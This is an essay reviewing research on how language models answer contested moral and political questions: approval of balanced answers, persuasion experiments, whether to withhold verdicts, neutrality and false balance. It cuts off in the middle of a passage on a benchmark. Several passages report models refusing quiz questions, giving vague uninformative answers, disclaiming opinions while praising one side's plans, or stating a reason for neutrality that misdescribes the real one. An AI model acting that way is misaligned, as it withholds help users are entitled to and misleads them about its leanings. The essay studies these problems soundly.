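Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers changed the answers by instructing the models to be neutral. People then rated the answers as better and saw less slant in them, especially if they were Republicans. According to Harrison, people were also more likely to trust the neutral answers. These answers used words such as "complex" and "careful" more often, so some of the improvement may come from a cautious tone rather than fairer coverage of the arguments.

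### What approval cannot show

Readers may approve of an answer that is wrong. The statements in the PARETO study covered approval, bias, fairness, the quality of the summary and whether the answer included the reader's view. None asked about accuracy, and most readers could not have checked the facts. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval does not make an answer true. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push the best equal-approval answer towards accuracy. This depends on people noticing the errors, and the study leaves it for future research to test. Hall similarly notes that people may see a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted.

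People's judgements of fairness seem unreliable. Participants were slightly less likely (by up to 2%) to agree that an answer was "fair" when it was balanced than when it argued only their own side. If people were judging how well an answer treated both sides, the balanced answer should have scored much higher. All seven ratings were correlated, and Stray and colleagues believe they reflect a single underlying attitude to the answer.

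To avoid this problem, Stray originally proposed asking people whether an answer fairly included their view among others, rather than whether it was the text they wanted. The 2026 study has a statement about whether the answer includes the reader's view, but its main results use plain approval. The pattern was similar for every statement, which suggests that the results don't depend much on the wording, but also that people don't easily separate these judgements.

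High approval doesn't rule out evasion either. The study included no refusals or deliberately vague answers. Its balanced answers contained real arguments, so their scores are weak evidence of how people would rate a vague reply that mentions "many perspectives" and gives none. Someone who trained a model to maximise approval would need to check separately that it wasn't learning to give pleasant but uninformative answers. Ratings also can't settle whether approval is the right goal for a model, because that is a moral question.

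The results are also limited in scope. All the participants were Americans recruited online, and they rated answers to questions that other people had asked. The 20 issues concerned what the law or an institution should do, and none concerned eating meat or other private conduct. The abortion question, for instance, was whether abortion should be legal. Two people who both think it should be might react very differently to an answer about its morality if only one of them thinks it is wrong.

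### Does moral advice change people's minds?

Approving of an answer is different from being influenced by it, so measuring influence takes a different kind of experiment. An early example is *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its replies were arguments for the sacrifice and others were arguments against it.

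The researchers then recruited 1,851 Americans and showed each of them one of these replies. Each participant then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, they could save the five by diverting the trolley towards one person, and in the other by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. The advice shifted judgements in both versions. In the bridge version, where most people normally oppose pushing the stranger, the majority sided with whichever advice they had read. Telling participants that the advice came from ChatGPT rather than a moral advisor made almost no difference.

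Most participants did not notice the influence. When asked, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements that participants thought they would have made alone still differed according to the advice they had read, so some of them must have been wrong.

These results come from the 767 participants who could identify both the advice and its source afterwards. The researchers planned this exclusion in advance, but it removed 59% of participants after they had read the advice. People who remember advice may also be those who took it most seriously, so the effect on an ordinary, less attentive reader is probably smaller. Many people are also unfamiliar with the trolley problem and may hold firmer views on abortion or capital punishment.

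Later work found a similar influence on some decisions beyond the trolley problem. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants in total. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's, including some decisions that were not moral ones. It had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily swayed by both experts and ChatGPT. Trust in AI did not predict how easily people were swayed.

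### Does a political lean change people's minds?

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports experiments in which Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a model and then made decisions about those topics. The model had a liberal bias, a conservative one or no partisan bias, and participants did not know which. The researchers concluded that biased models can influence such decisions. It remains unclear from this whether the milder lean of an ordinary chatbot does too.

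*Hidden Persuaders* (2024), by Yujin Potter and colleagues, came closer to testing that. Before the 2024 American presidential election, people talked about politics with several models that had no instructions to persuade them. According to Stray, participants of every political orientation became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. But the instructions told the models to include their "own subjective thoughts", which many chatbots would not volunteer by default.

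The newest evidence is the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, in which models detectably shifted people's policy views only when instructed to argue a side. Each participant considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and the researchers assigned the type of conversation separately for each proposal. The comparison is fairly clean because the models with and without instructions to argue came from the same set. The researchers had also set in advance the smallest effect that would matter, and their data rule out an effect that large for models without such instructions.

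Models that argued a side substantially influenced participants' choices. A model arguing the conservative side multiplied the odds that a participant would choose that side by 2.16, while one arguing the liberal side multiplied them by 0.65. Someone otherwise equally likely to choose either side would have a 68% chance of choosing the conservative side after the conservative argument and a 39% chance after the liberal one. People with firmer views would move less. Participants also moved less when the model argued against their own party, but their trust in language models, familiarity with them and interest in politics made no detectable difference.

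Aldahoul and colleagues also report an average effect of 3.5 percentage points across all conversations, and compare it with effects of 0.7 to 2.3 points on vote choice in studies of campaign advertising. The average depends on how many participants talked to a model that argued a side. The researchers chose that number, so the average is a poor estimate of how much ordinary chatbot use changes political opinions.

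The instructions may explain why this result differs from that of *Hidden Persuaders*. Potter and colleagues invited the models to give opinions, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues told theirs to stay on topic and otherwise behave naturally. If so, a model's lean has more influence when the model states it as an opinion. But one study measured support for a candidate and the other support for specific policies, and the models were from different years. A direct test would give some readers an answer with both sides' arguments and others the same answer with a verdict added, then measure whether they approved of the answer and whether it changed their minds.

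## Should a model withhold its verdict on contested moral questions?

The case for withholding a verdict is strongest when a user asks what the law should be and weakest when a user wants help with a private decision. Most of the arguments come from older debates about what a state may impose on its citizens and when people should rely on someone else's moral judgement.

### The argument for withholding

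The argument has four premises:

1. Reasonable people disagree about contested moral questions.
2. A single model talks to a very large public, so its verdicts could narrow the range of opinion.
3. The model's developer has no mandate to settle moral disputes.
4. The model's verdicts are unstable.

The first premise draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will always have conflicting beliefs about what is valuable. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applies this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that even if a developer had found the true moral theory, evidence and reason alone would probably not persuade everyone else. Building AI on that theory would impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. Gabriel wants developers to look for principles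 that people can accept for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. For example, one person may support human rights because life is sacred and another because such rights reduce suffering.

Rawls also argued for public reason, the idea that citizens should be able to justify their basic political arrangements to each other without relying on disputed religious or philosophical doctrines. On this view, a state could not defend its abortion law by making a claim about when the soul enters the body. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems that help run society's basic institutions must also meet a standard of public justification.

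However, a chatbot that calls eating meat wrong doesn't force anyone to stop. Rawls was concerned with political power, and Gabriel with the principles that govern AI systems, some of which will act on people's behalf. Reasonable disagreement is a good reason for a model to describe opposing views fairly. The argument that it should also withhold its verdict needs a further premise about the model's influence or its developer's authority.

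### Do people defer to a model's verdict?

Philosophers distinguish judging someone's reasons for yourself from deferring, which means believing something because that person said it. Deferring to a physicist about matter seems fine, but many people find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor said so. To explain this, philosophers including Hills, Howell and Crisp argue that moral deference limits a person's moral growth or shows a lack of virtue.

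Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether people defer to models in this way, using everyday dilemmas such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 as promised or to a stranger online for $300. In the first study, 189 people in the United Kingdom read advice written by GPT-4o. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. Telling participants that a philosopher had written the advice made no detectable difference, although they rated the philosopher as more trustworthy.

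In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot about problems of their own choosing. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. For example, it told one person with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and buy three kinds of potted plant. The participants who got useless advice rated the chatbot much lower, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

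The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons the chatbot gave for a selfish recommendation. A recommendation without reasons, padded out with a summary of the dilemma, made answers 6.9 points more selfish on average. Adding reasons did not make it detectably more persuasive. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, moved answers 6.9 points in the other direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation if it seems good enough, without being convinced by the reasons for it.

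This supports withholding the verdict, because it suggests that much of the persuasion comes from the verdict itself and that adding reasons doesn't lead people to judge for themselves instead of deferring. But the "good" reasons came from the selfish advice used in the first study, which that study's participants rated only 39 out of 100 for quality on average. Better arguments might have persuaded people more than a bare recommendation did. The studies also measured changes in individual answers after a single exchange, so they don't show that a model narrows the range of opinion in a whole population.

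### Who could authorise a verdict?

Gabriel asks who has the right to choose the principles that AI follows. Nobody elected the staff of OpenAI or Google to decide whether euthanasia is wrong. Newspaper editors are also unelected, and most people accept that newspapers publish opinions. But readers know that an editorial is the newspaper's opinion, and they can usually find one that disagrees. A model's verdict can look like impartial calculation, and if a few companies' models all lean the same way, users may not find a different view by switching models.

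A model's verdict also lacks an obvious author. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for them. If nobody at the company will defend the claim that euthanasia is wrong, then on their view the model's saying so gives a user no reason to believe it. If the company does defend the claim, its mandate to do so is again in question.

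A developer might try to give a model's verdicts legitimacy by having it state the majority's view. Gabriel points out that methods for combining individual views run into impossibility results. If three equally large groups rank three policies on assisted dying differently, for example, a majority can prefer the first policy to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so that no policy is the majority's choice.

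| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban it | Allow it for the terminally ill | Allow it for all adults |
| B | Allow it for the terminally ill | Allow it for all adults | Ban it |
| C | Allow it for all adults | Ban it | Allow it for the terminally ill |

Group C thinks the law should treat all adults alike. Two groups out of three prefer a ban to allowing it for the terminally ill, and two prefer allowing it for the terminally ill to allowing it for everyone. But two also prefer allowing it for everyone to a ban. Whichever policy the model endorsed, a majority would prefer another. Not every dispute has this structure, but those that do have no majority verdict for a model to report.

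The mandate premise also counts against rules that require neutrality. Nobody authorised developers to decide which questions are contested, and a company that has its model survey opinions on abortion but condemn slavery has made that decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* makes a similar point, that choosing any procedure for aligning AI involves moral assumptions. Developers can't avoid these choices, but they can publish them and let outsiders challenge them.

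The fourth premise is the easiest to support for some models. Elkins and Chun found that adding "not" to a question can reverse the action these models endorse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and have no stable standpoint of their own. But instability is a reason for a given model to withhold only the verdicts that change with how the user asks.

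### Can withholding a verdict be neutral?

The argument also assumes that a model can avoid taking sides by withholding its verdict. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, reject this. They give several reasons why no model can be politically neutral:

- Neutrality is itself based on values such as tolerance and civility.
- There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political positions too.
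- Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can confirm that an answer was neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and intentions are hard to discern.
- Training data and human raters introduce biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still lean in a single reply because its output varies by chance.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The point about moderate views counts against a model that gives centrist verdicts, but not against one that gives no verdict. An answer may also be neutral even if no one can confirm that it is. The objection that neutrality depends on valuing tolerance is harder to answer, though Fisher and colleagues accept that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who share that value. This kind would justify political principles without claiming that one way of life is better than another.

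Deciding what to include is a more practical problem. An answer on abortion that discusses bodily autonomy and health but leaves out the moral status of the foetus favours one side without giving a verdict. This can also happen when nobody has asked a moral question. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) gives the example of a request for new car recommendations, where the model's choice of cars has consequences for the environment.

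Fisher and colleagues give the best reply, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that neutrality is a matter of degree. An answer about abortion that omits a minor argument is closer to neutral than one that omits a major argument, and both are closer than one that tells the reader what to think. Stray's standard of maximum equal approval is one way to measure how far an answer falls short of neutrality.

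The claim that silence favours existing practice also needs qualifying. Someone who eats meat and asks whether to stop will probably go on eating it if the model declines to answer. But a both-sides answer may describe how farmers keep pigs, and if the person has never thought about that, it could change their behaviour more than a bare verdict would. Which side gains from inaction also varies, since a reply that changes nothing leaves abortion legal in some places and banned in others. A developer who had the model give verdicts to offset the advantage to existing practice would first have to decide which practices are wrong, which brings back the problem of mandate.

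### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, so they propose eight approximations of it. Four apply to a single reply, three to a whole system, and one to all the models in use.

| Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model does not answer | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
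| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | The reply may confuse users or hint at a side |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Replies are long, someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views may look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The answer can still influence people |
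| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Replies ignore personal circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own bias | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different biases compete | Users get contradictory answers, and some models may be unsafe |

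Reflective neutrality is neutral only in that it gives every user the same service. If two siblings disagreed about whether their father belongs in a care home, a model that told each of them what they already thought would not help the family agree.

For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that shows a model's leanings on different kinds of issues, with separate labels for different countries. They warn that a government could abuse such a label, for instance by requiring it to show how far a model supports the current leader.

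They offer an example of a decision tree for choosing among the first four. If a user tells the model to answer as a Republican, it should do so and make the slant clear. If a question isn't seriously debated, such as whether slavery should exist, it should answer directly. If there are several common views, as on gun control, it should present them. If there are too many views to cover fairly, as on who was the best president, it should give partial information or avoid the question.

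### What models did

Fisher and colleagues then tested which approximations ten models used. Their prompts included 44 questions about voting procedures, 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 30 harmful political requests and 150 political opinion questions. They used GPT-4o to sort the replies. The table shows the four models they discuss in most detail.

| Model | Voting: direct answer | Human rights: direct answer | Human rights: several views | Harmful requests: refusal | Political opinions: several views |
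|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 65% | 35% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 8% | 69% | 93% | 98% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91% | 21% | 77% | 17% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 65% | 15% | 70% | 92% |

On political opinions, all four models mostly presented several views. R1 took a side without saying so in 21% of its replies, compared with 8% for Llama and 1% or less for Claude and GPT-4o. When instructed to answer as a Republican or a Democrat, Claude gave a one-sided answer labelled as such every time, and GPT-4o did so in 84% of cases. R1 refused few harmful requests outright, but it avoided another 67% of them by giving a related reply.

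The human-rights questions divided the models most. Under the decision tree, the models should have answered all of them directly, but Claude and R1 usually presented several views. The Universal Declaration covers paid holidays as well as torture, and Gabriel notes that rights to goods and services have much less support worldwide than rights not to be harmed. Presenting several views may therefore be reasonable for paid holidays but would be hard to defend for torture, and the published percentages don't separate the two kinds of right.

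Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 75% of the time, on samples of 15 replies per set of questions. The human-rights figures for these four models are all multiples of 1/48, so they seem to rest on one reply per question, although the researchers describe 20 wordings of each. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that they answer differently.

All ten models are now old. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions in two political quizzes. A quiz forces a choice, so these refusals don't show that the models would refuse to discuss the same issues in conversation.

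### Advice and hidden leanings

A person who asks for moral advice often has to act, and a survey of opinions may not help them decide. Defenders of withholding can reply that a model can help a great deal without giving a verdict, by correcting a false belief, pointing out someone whose interests the user has forgotten, or asking a question that makes the choice clearer. "I can't say which is better" may also be the most accurate answer to a close question, rather than an evasion. *Who Gets the Kidney?* notes that people hesitate over moral dilemmas when the considerations conflict, when the options are hard to tell apart, or when they are reluctant to decide what happens to someone else.

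That reply doesn't work when one option is clearly better for the user. If a man asks whether he must keep lending money to a brother who gambles it away, a friend would probably tell him to stop. A model that said only that families see this differently would be less useful than the friend. The worry about imposing values on the public is also much weaker here, because the man asked for the advice, it concerns one person's conduct, and no law depends on it.

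A model may also decline to give an opinion but reveal a leaning in other tasks. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) describes models that disclaim personal opinions on political candidates but praise users' plans, which implies that the plans are good. If a model congratulates people on joining one campaign and responds coolly to those joining another, its disclaimer misleads users about its leanings.

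Developers could reduce or disclose the lean without having the model give a verdict in every conversation. For example, they could publish a label saying that a model's essays tend to oppose the death penalty. But few users would read it, and Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people who knew about the bias. A verdict may disclose more than a label, because the user sees it when it matters. Still, a user who sees a verdict on the death penalty learns little about how the model will summarise an article on immigration. A disclaimer therefore isn't enough, but the objection doesn't establish that models should give verdicts.

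### Between a verdict and silence

A model has options besides giving a verdict or withholding it, though most of these arguments treat those two as the only ones. Suppose a woman's 84-year-old father has dementia and has fallen twice this month. She once promised never to put him in a care home, and she asks a model whether it would be wrong to do so now. The replies below are invented.

| Type of reply | Example |
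|---|---|
| Conditional answer | "If someone can be with him at night, keep your promise. If nobody can, moving him is right, because he isn't safe alone." |
| Disclosed view with reasons | "I lean towards moving him. You made the promise before he was ill, and another fall could kill him. Someone who takes promises more strictly would disagree." |
| Several views, each from within | "If a promise to a parent binds you, try every kind of home care first. If preventing harm matters most, move him soon. If people should run their own lives for as long as they can, ask him on a clear day and respect his answer." |

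The daughter can find out the facts that the conditional answer depends on, so it may settle the matter for her. The answer also contains a moral judgement, that safety outweighs the promise when nobody can stay overnight. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that people disagree about which details of a case should count and how much, so someone has to choose how a model that imitates human judgement weighs them.

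The disclosed view is the most open about where the model leans. But "I lean towards moving him" suggests a settled opinion, which is misleading if the model would have said the opposite in response to a differently worded question. Landes and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that stating the reasons will stop the daughter from simply deferring to the model.

The third reply depends on her values. An answer that covers the whole range of reasonable views shows what researchers call Overton pluralism. A model can also be steerable, meaning that the user chooses the perspective. If the daughter says she is a Confucian and asks what her duties are, a steerable model would answer from within that tradition. Neither kind of pluralism requires the model to rank the perspectives. Covering all of them takes longer and leaves her to choose, while answering from one may only confirm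 what she already believes.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, propose a different way to judge such replies. They reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, usually from human annotators or experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that where reasonable people disagree, there is usually no single correct answer to compare with. They would assess a model as we assess each other, by whether it is reasonable. A reasonable adviser, on their account,

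- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range,
- justifies them with adequate reasons,
- treats morally similar cases alike, and
- makes understandable mistakes.

A reply that tells the daughter to move her father and one that tells her to keep him at home could both score well by these standards. Each would have to identify what matters in the case, connect it to reasons, and draw a conclusion that follows from them. A reply that ignored the father's wishes would score badly whatever it concluded. A model would also score badly if it told the daughter to keep her promise but told a son in the same position to break his.

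Snoswell and colleagues also want models to notice when they need more information, which only three of the 69 papers tested. The daughter doesn't say whether she can afford a night carer or what her father wants now, and a good adviser would ask before choosing any of the replies in the table. Most tests can't reward asking because they supply a complete scenario and allow only one reply. None of the papers checked whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict, so even a well-argued verdict may be arbitrary.

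Asking the daughter a question and then giving a conditional answer seems best, because she can act on it and see what would change the advice. If she asked whether the state should pay for her father's care, presenting several views would be more appropriate, because the answer would affect taxpayers who disagree with her.

### Which premises can evidence settle?

Surveys can show that people disagree about a question, but not that the disagreement is reasonable, because that depends on the quality of the arguments on each side. Researchers could at least check whether the disagreement persists among people who know the facts and can state the opposing case accurately.

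Whether verdicts narrow public opinion is an empirical question, but measuring persuasion doesn't answer it. If a verdict moves everyone five points in the same direction, the average changes and people remain as far apart as before. Opinion narrows if people far from the verdict move further than those near it. Suppose each person's opinion is x, the model's verdict is v, and everyone moves a fraction k of the way towards the verdict:

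new opinion = x + k(v − x).

The spread of opinion then shrinks by the same fraction, so with k = 0.1, a standard deviation of 20 points falls to 18. To test for this, researchers would have to assign people to different models for months and compare the spread before and after. They would also need a group that received answers presenting both sides, because such answers could also reduce the spread by drawing people towards the middle.

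Researchers can already measure how unstable a model's verdicts are, and developers may be able to make them more stable, so the fourth premise could be true of one model but not its successor. Unstable verdicts are also less likely to push the whole public in one direction, since users who word their questions differently may get opposite answers. Strong evidence for the fourth premise would therefore weaken part of the worry about reach.

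The objection about advice could be tested too. Researchers could give families who face a decision about care a verdict, a conditional answer or a survey of views, and ask them months later whether the reply helped and whether they could explain their choice. No experiment can show whether a developer has a mandate. A poll might find that most people would accept moral verdicts from a company's model, but whether their consent gives the company any authority over those who object is itself a contested moral question.

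## When is a both-sides answer false balance, and do models give such answers?

A both-sides answer is false balance when it makes a weak position look as well supported as a strong one. On factual questions, expert consensus usually shows whether an answer does this. Moral questions have no comparable authority, so it is much harder to tell when a both-sides answer is misleading. Researchers have tested models for false balance on science and politics, but hardly at all on moral questions.

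### Where the idea comes from

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) made the idea well known with *Balance as bias*, a study of how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. They took a random sample of 636 news articles and recorded how each treated the claim that humans contribute to warming. The table covers the 340 articles that dealt with this claim.

| How the article treated the causes of warming | Share of articles |
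|---|---|
| Gave human causes and purely natural ones roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Presented both views but emphasised human causes | 35.29% |
| Emphasised doubts about human causes | 6.18% |
| Presented only human causes | 5.88% |

Boykoff and Boykoff thought the articles in the second row matched the science best. Those articles also mentioned the sceptics, so the fault in the first row was giving them too much weight. Reporters were following a professional norm of giving both sides of a dispute roughly equal attention. Earlier research suggested that reporters can follow this norm instead of checking claims, which many have neither the time nor the expertise to do.

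The same study shows how easily the idea of false balance can be extended from facts to values. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who wrote that equal weight is a sound rule for political and social issues and causes trouble only when reporters apply it to science. But they also found that 78.20% of 367 articles on what governments should do about warming gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent courses of action. They called this coverage deficient because scientists had called for immediate, mandatory emissions cuts. Whether to make cuts mandatory depends partly on who should bear the cost, which climate science can't settle.

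The Inkstain blog post *boykoff revisited* (2008) criticises the study for mixing these questions. It notes that Max Boykoff himself separated them in a 2008 article, where he described human influence on the climate as a matter of scientific consensus and the seriousness of the threat as a judgement open to legitimate debate. The 52.65% figure is therefore good evidence of false balance, but the 78.20% figure is much weaker evidence.

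A recent definition is also hard to apply to moral questions. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible or significant "despite a clear consensus or evidence favoring one side". A reply that gave equal credit to the claims that abortion does and doesn't cause breast cancer would fit this definition, because large studies have found no such effect. A reply that gave equal credit to two views of the foetus's moral status is harder to classify, since no study could show which view is right.

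### What could stand in for scientific consensus?

The simplest test for false balance would be whether the public widely agrees on the question. That test works for slavery, but it would also make eating meat look nearly settled, even though its popularity doesn't strengthen the arguments for it.

Human-rights law is more precise. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, bans torture and slavery without exception. A model could reasonably treat both as settled, although some of the models that Fisher and colleagues tested often presented several views on human-rights questions. The covenant is less useful on contested questions. It allows countries that still have the death penalty to impose it for the most serious crimes, while a later protocol commits the countries that join it to abolition. The covenant has no explicit rule on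 abortion and doesn't deal with eating animals. Treaties also record what governments were willing to sign, which may differ from what is right.

Moral philosophers have at least studied the arguments. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world. The table gives the figures for three moral questions from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Each percentage includes both people who accept an answer and people who only lean towards it.

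| Question | Most common answer | Rival answers | Other | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester, with no special circumstances | Permissible: 81.7% | Impermissible: 13.1% | 5.8% | 1,122 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible: 75.1% | Permissible: 17.7% | 7.2% | 1,122 |
| Eating animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances | Both permissible: 48.0% | Only animal products permissible: 26.5%; neither permissible: 18.4% | 12.5% | 1,764 |

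The answers on eating animals add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse several, but at least 40% of respondents endorsed only the view that eating animals is wrong. So philosophers are closely divided about eating meat, while large majorities favour one side on early abortion and capital punishment.

### Does a large majority of philosophers settle the question?

A majority of 82% to 13% among people who know the arguments is some evidence about which arguments are better. The evidence is weaker if the philosophers didn't reach their views independently, and they largely read the same books and work in similar universities. Many also share a belief that bears on abortion, since 67.0% in the same survey accepted or leaned towards atheism and 18.9% towards theism. Someone who opposes abortion for religious reasons could fairly reply that much of the majority rejects their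 starting point. The published totals don't show how strongly views on abortion correlate with views on God.

Philosophers also lack the feedback that makes other experts reliable. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) draws on research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, which found that expert intuition can be trusted where events follow learnable patterns and experts have had long practice with feedback. Climate scientists can check their predictions against temperature records, but no measurement can show that a philosopher is wrong about abortion, though a colleague may find a contradiction in the argument. In the survey, 26.1% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral anti-realism, roughly the view that there are no objective moral facts. If they are right, philosophers cannot be experts on such facts.

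The survey does settle the narrower question of what philosophers think. A reply that describes them as evenly split over early abortion is factually wrong, and so gives false balance, though the 13% minority is too large to treat like believers in a flat Earth. Philosophers are split over eating meat, and a reply can accurately say so. A model can present the arguments on both sides of the abortion debate without false balance, provided it doesn't suggest that the two sides have equal support among philosophers. Whether those arguments are equally good is still open to dispute, and a survey of philosophers can't settle it.

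### Five tests for a both-sides answer

Without an authority on the merits, a reader can still check what an answer does. Five questions help to tell principled neutrality from evasion:

1. **Does the answer correct factual errors on either side?** Withholding a moral verdict is no reason to leave a false claim standing.
2. **Does the model treat mirrored questions alike?** A model that surveys both sides for one user and agrees with the other is not neutral.
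3. **Does it give a verdict where agreement is near universal?** If it is just as noncommittal about slavery, its neutrality on abortion is probably a habit.
4. **Does it say why it withholds a verdict?** The reason should be about the question. "As an AI, I don't have opinions" would fit any question at all.
5. **Does the reader learn what the dispute turns on?** People who agree on the facts may still disagree about one or two moral claims, and a good answer identifies them.

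Suppose an American user asks whether it is wrong to execute murderers, and adds that execution is at least cheaper than life in prison. Here are two invented answers.

A vague answer to a question about the death penalty might read: "This is a complex and deeply personal issue. Supporters say the death penalty saves money, deters crime and brings justice to families. Opponents say it is cruel, deters nobody and can kill innocent people. Both sides have valid points, so it is up to you."

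A specific answer about the death penalty might be, "In the United States, the death penalty usually costs more than life imprisonment, because trials and appeals take longer. Research hasn't settled whether it deters murder better than prison does. Executing someone known to be innocent is wrong, and both sides accept that. They disagree about whether a murderer can deserve to die, and whether the state may execute people when some convictions will be mistaken. I won't choose a side, because people who accept these facts still weigh what murderers deserve and the risk of error differently."

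| Test | Vague answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | Fails: it repeats the false claim about cost and leaves both claims about deterrence unexamined | Passes: it corrects the claim about cost and says that the evidence on deterrence is unsettled |
| Mirrored questions | Would probably pass, since the same text would suit a user who opposes executions | Would pass if it corrected an opponent's errors just as firmly |
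| Near-universal agreement | Fails: it reports the killing of innocent people only as an opponents' worry | Passes: it says that knowingly executing an innocent person is wrong |
| Reason for withholding | Fails: "valid points" on both sides could be said of almost any dispute | Passes: it explains what people weigh differently |
| What the dispute turns on | Fails: it lists six claims and doesn't say which ones matter once the facts are clear | Passes: it names desert and the risk of error |

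A researcher would need more than one pair of answers to fully show how a model treats mirrored questions or settled ones. To test mirrored questions, the researcher could ask whether executions are acceptable and include a false claim from an opponent of the death penalty, such as that research has proved executions never deter anyone. To test settled questions, the researcher would have to ask about something like slavery.

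The vague answer does best on mirrored questions, which Anthropic's even-handedness test measures most directly. The other tests are needed to catch this kind of evasion.

The tests have weaknesses. Someone must decide when agreement is near universal. The reason a model gives may also be untrue. If its developer trained it to stay neutral on a list of topics that includes the death penalty, an explanation about what offenders deserve and about risk may describe the dispute accurately but mislead readers about why the model doesn't take a side. Saying "I have been set up not to take sides on this" would then be more honest. The specific answer is also about twice as long as the vague one, so a strict word limit could make a careful model look evasive.

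### Do models give false balance on settled science?

False balance is easiest to measure where the facts are clear. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether models switch to it when a user doubts the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccine safety or evolution. The study collected 135,000 replies to single questions from three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). Some prompts asked about an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. The user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

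A grading model scored each reply for false balance from 0 to 3, and every model's scores stayed close to zero however sceptical the user was. Cheon also counted phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present a settled question as two-sided. On climate change, Llama's rate of assertive phrases rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one, while its rates of hedging and false balance barely changed. Assertive phrases increased less in Qwen's replies and hardly at all in Mistral's. When a judge compared pairs of Llama's replies, it rated the one to the sceptical user as more assertive 63.6% of the time, against 50% by chance.

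On vaccines, however, Llama's replies to myths became less assertive when the user was sceptical. As the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama's score for asserting established facts fell by 0.38, while its score for correcting myths rose by 0.50. Cheon used few questions for this part, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain.

Steady answers can also have different causes. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were 100% accurate for Llama and Qwen but only 72% accurate for Mistral. Mistral may therefore have held its position because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt, which would fit how its behaviour changed in longer conversations.

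These are small models, and the phrase counts would miss false balance in unusual wording. Cheon left a third set of prompts, about values, out of the main results and analysed it separately. The study is therefore not evidence that models handle moral disputes equally well.

### Does covering more views make an answer better?

For questions without an agreed answer, researchers have mostly measured how many views a reply covers. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 2,941 debatable questions with a set of reference answers, each written from one point of view. Its two criteria are whether a reply acknowledges the debate (dispute awareness) and whether it covers the reference views (perspective diversity).

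To score perspective diversity, they give a small language model the reply and measure how well it then predicts the text of each reference view. The measure is called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token).

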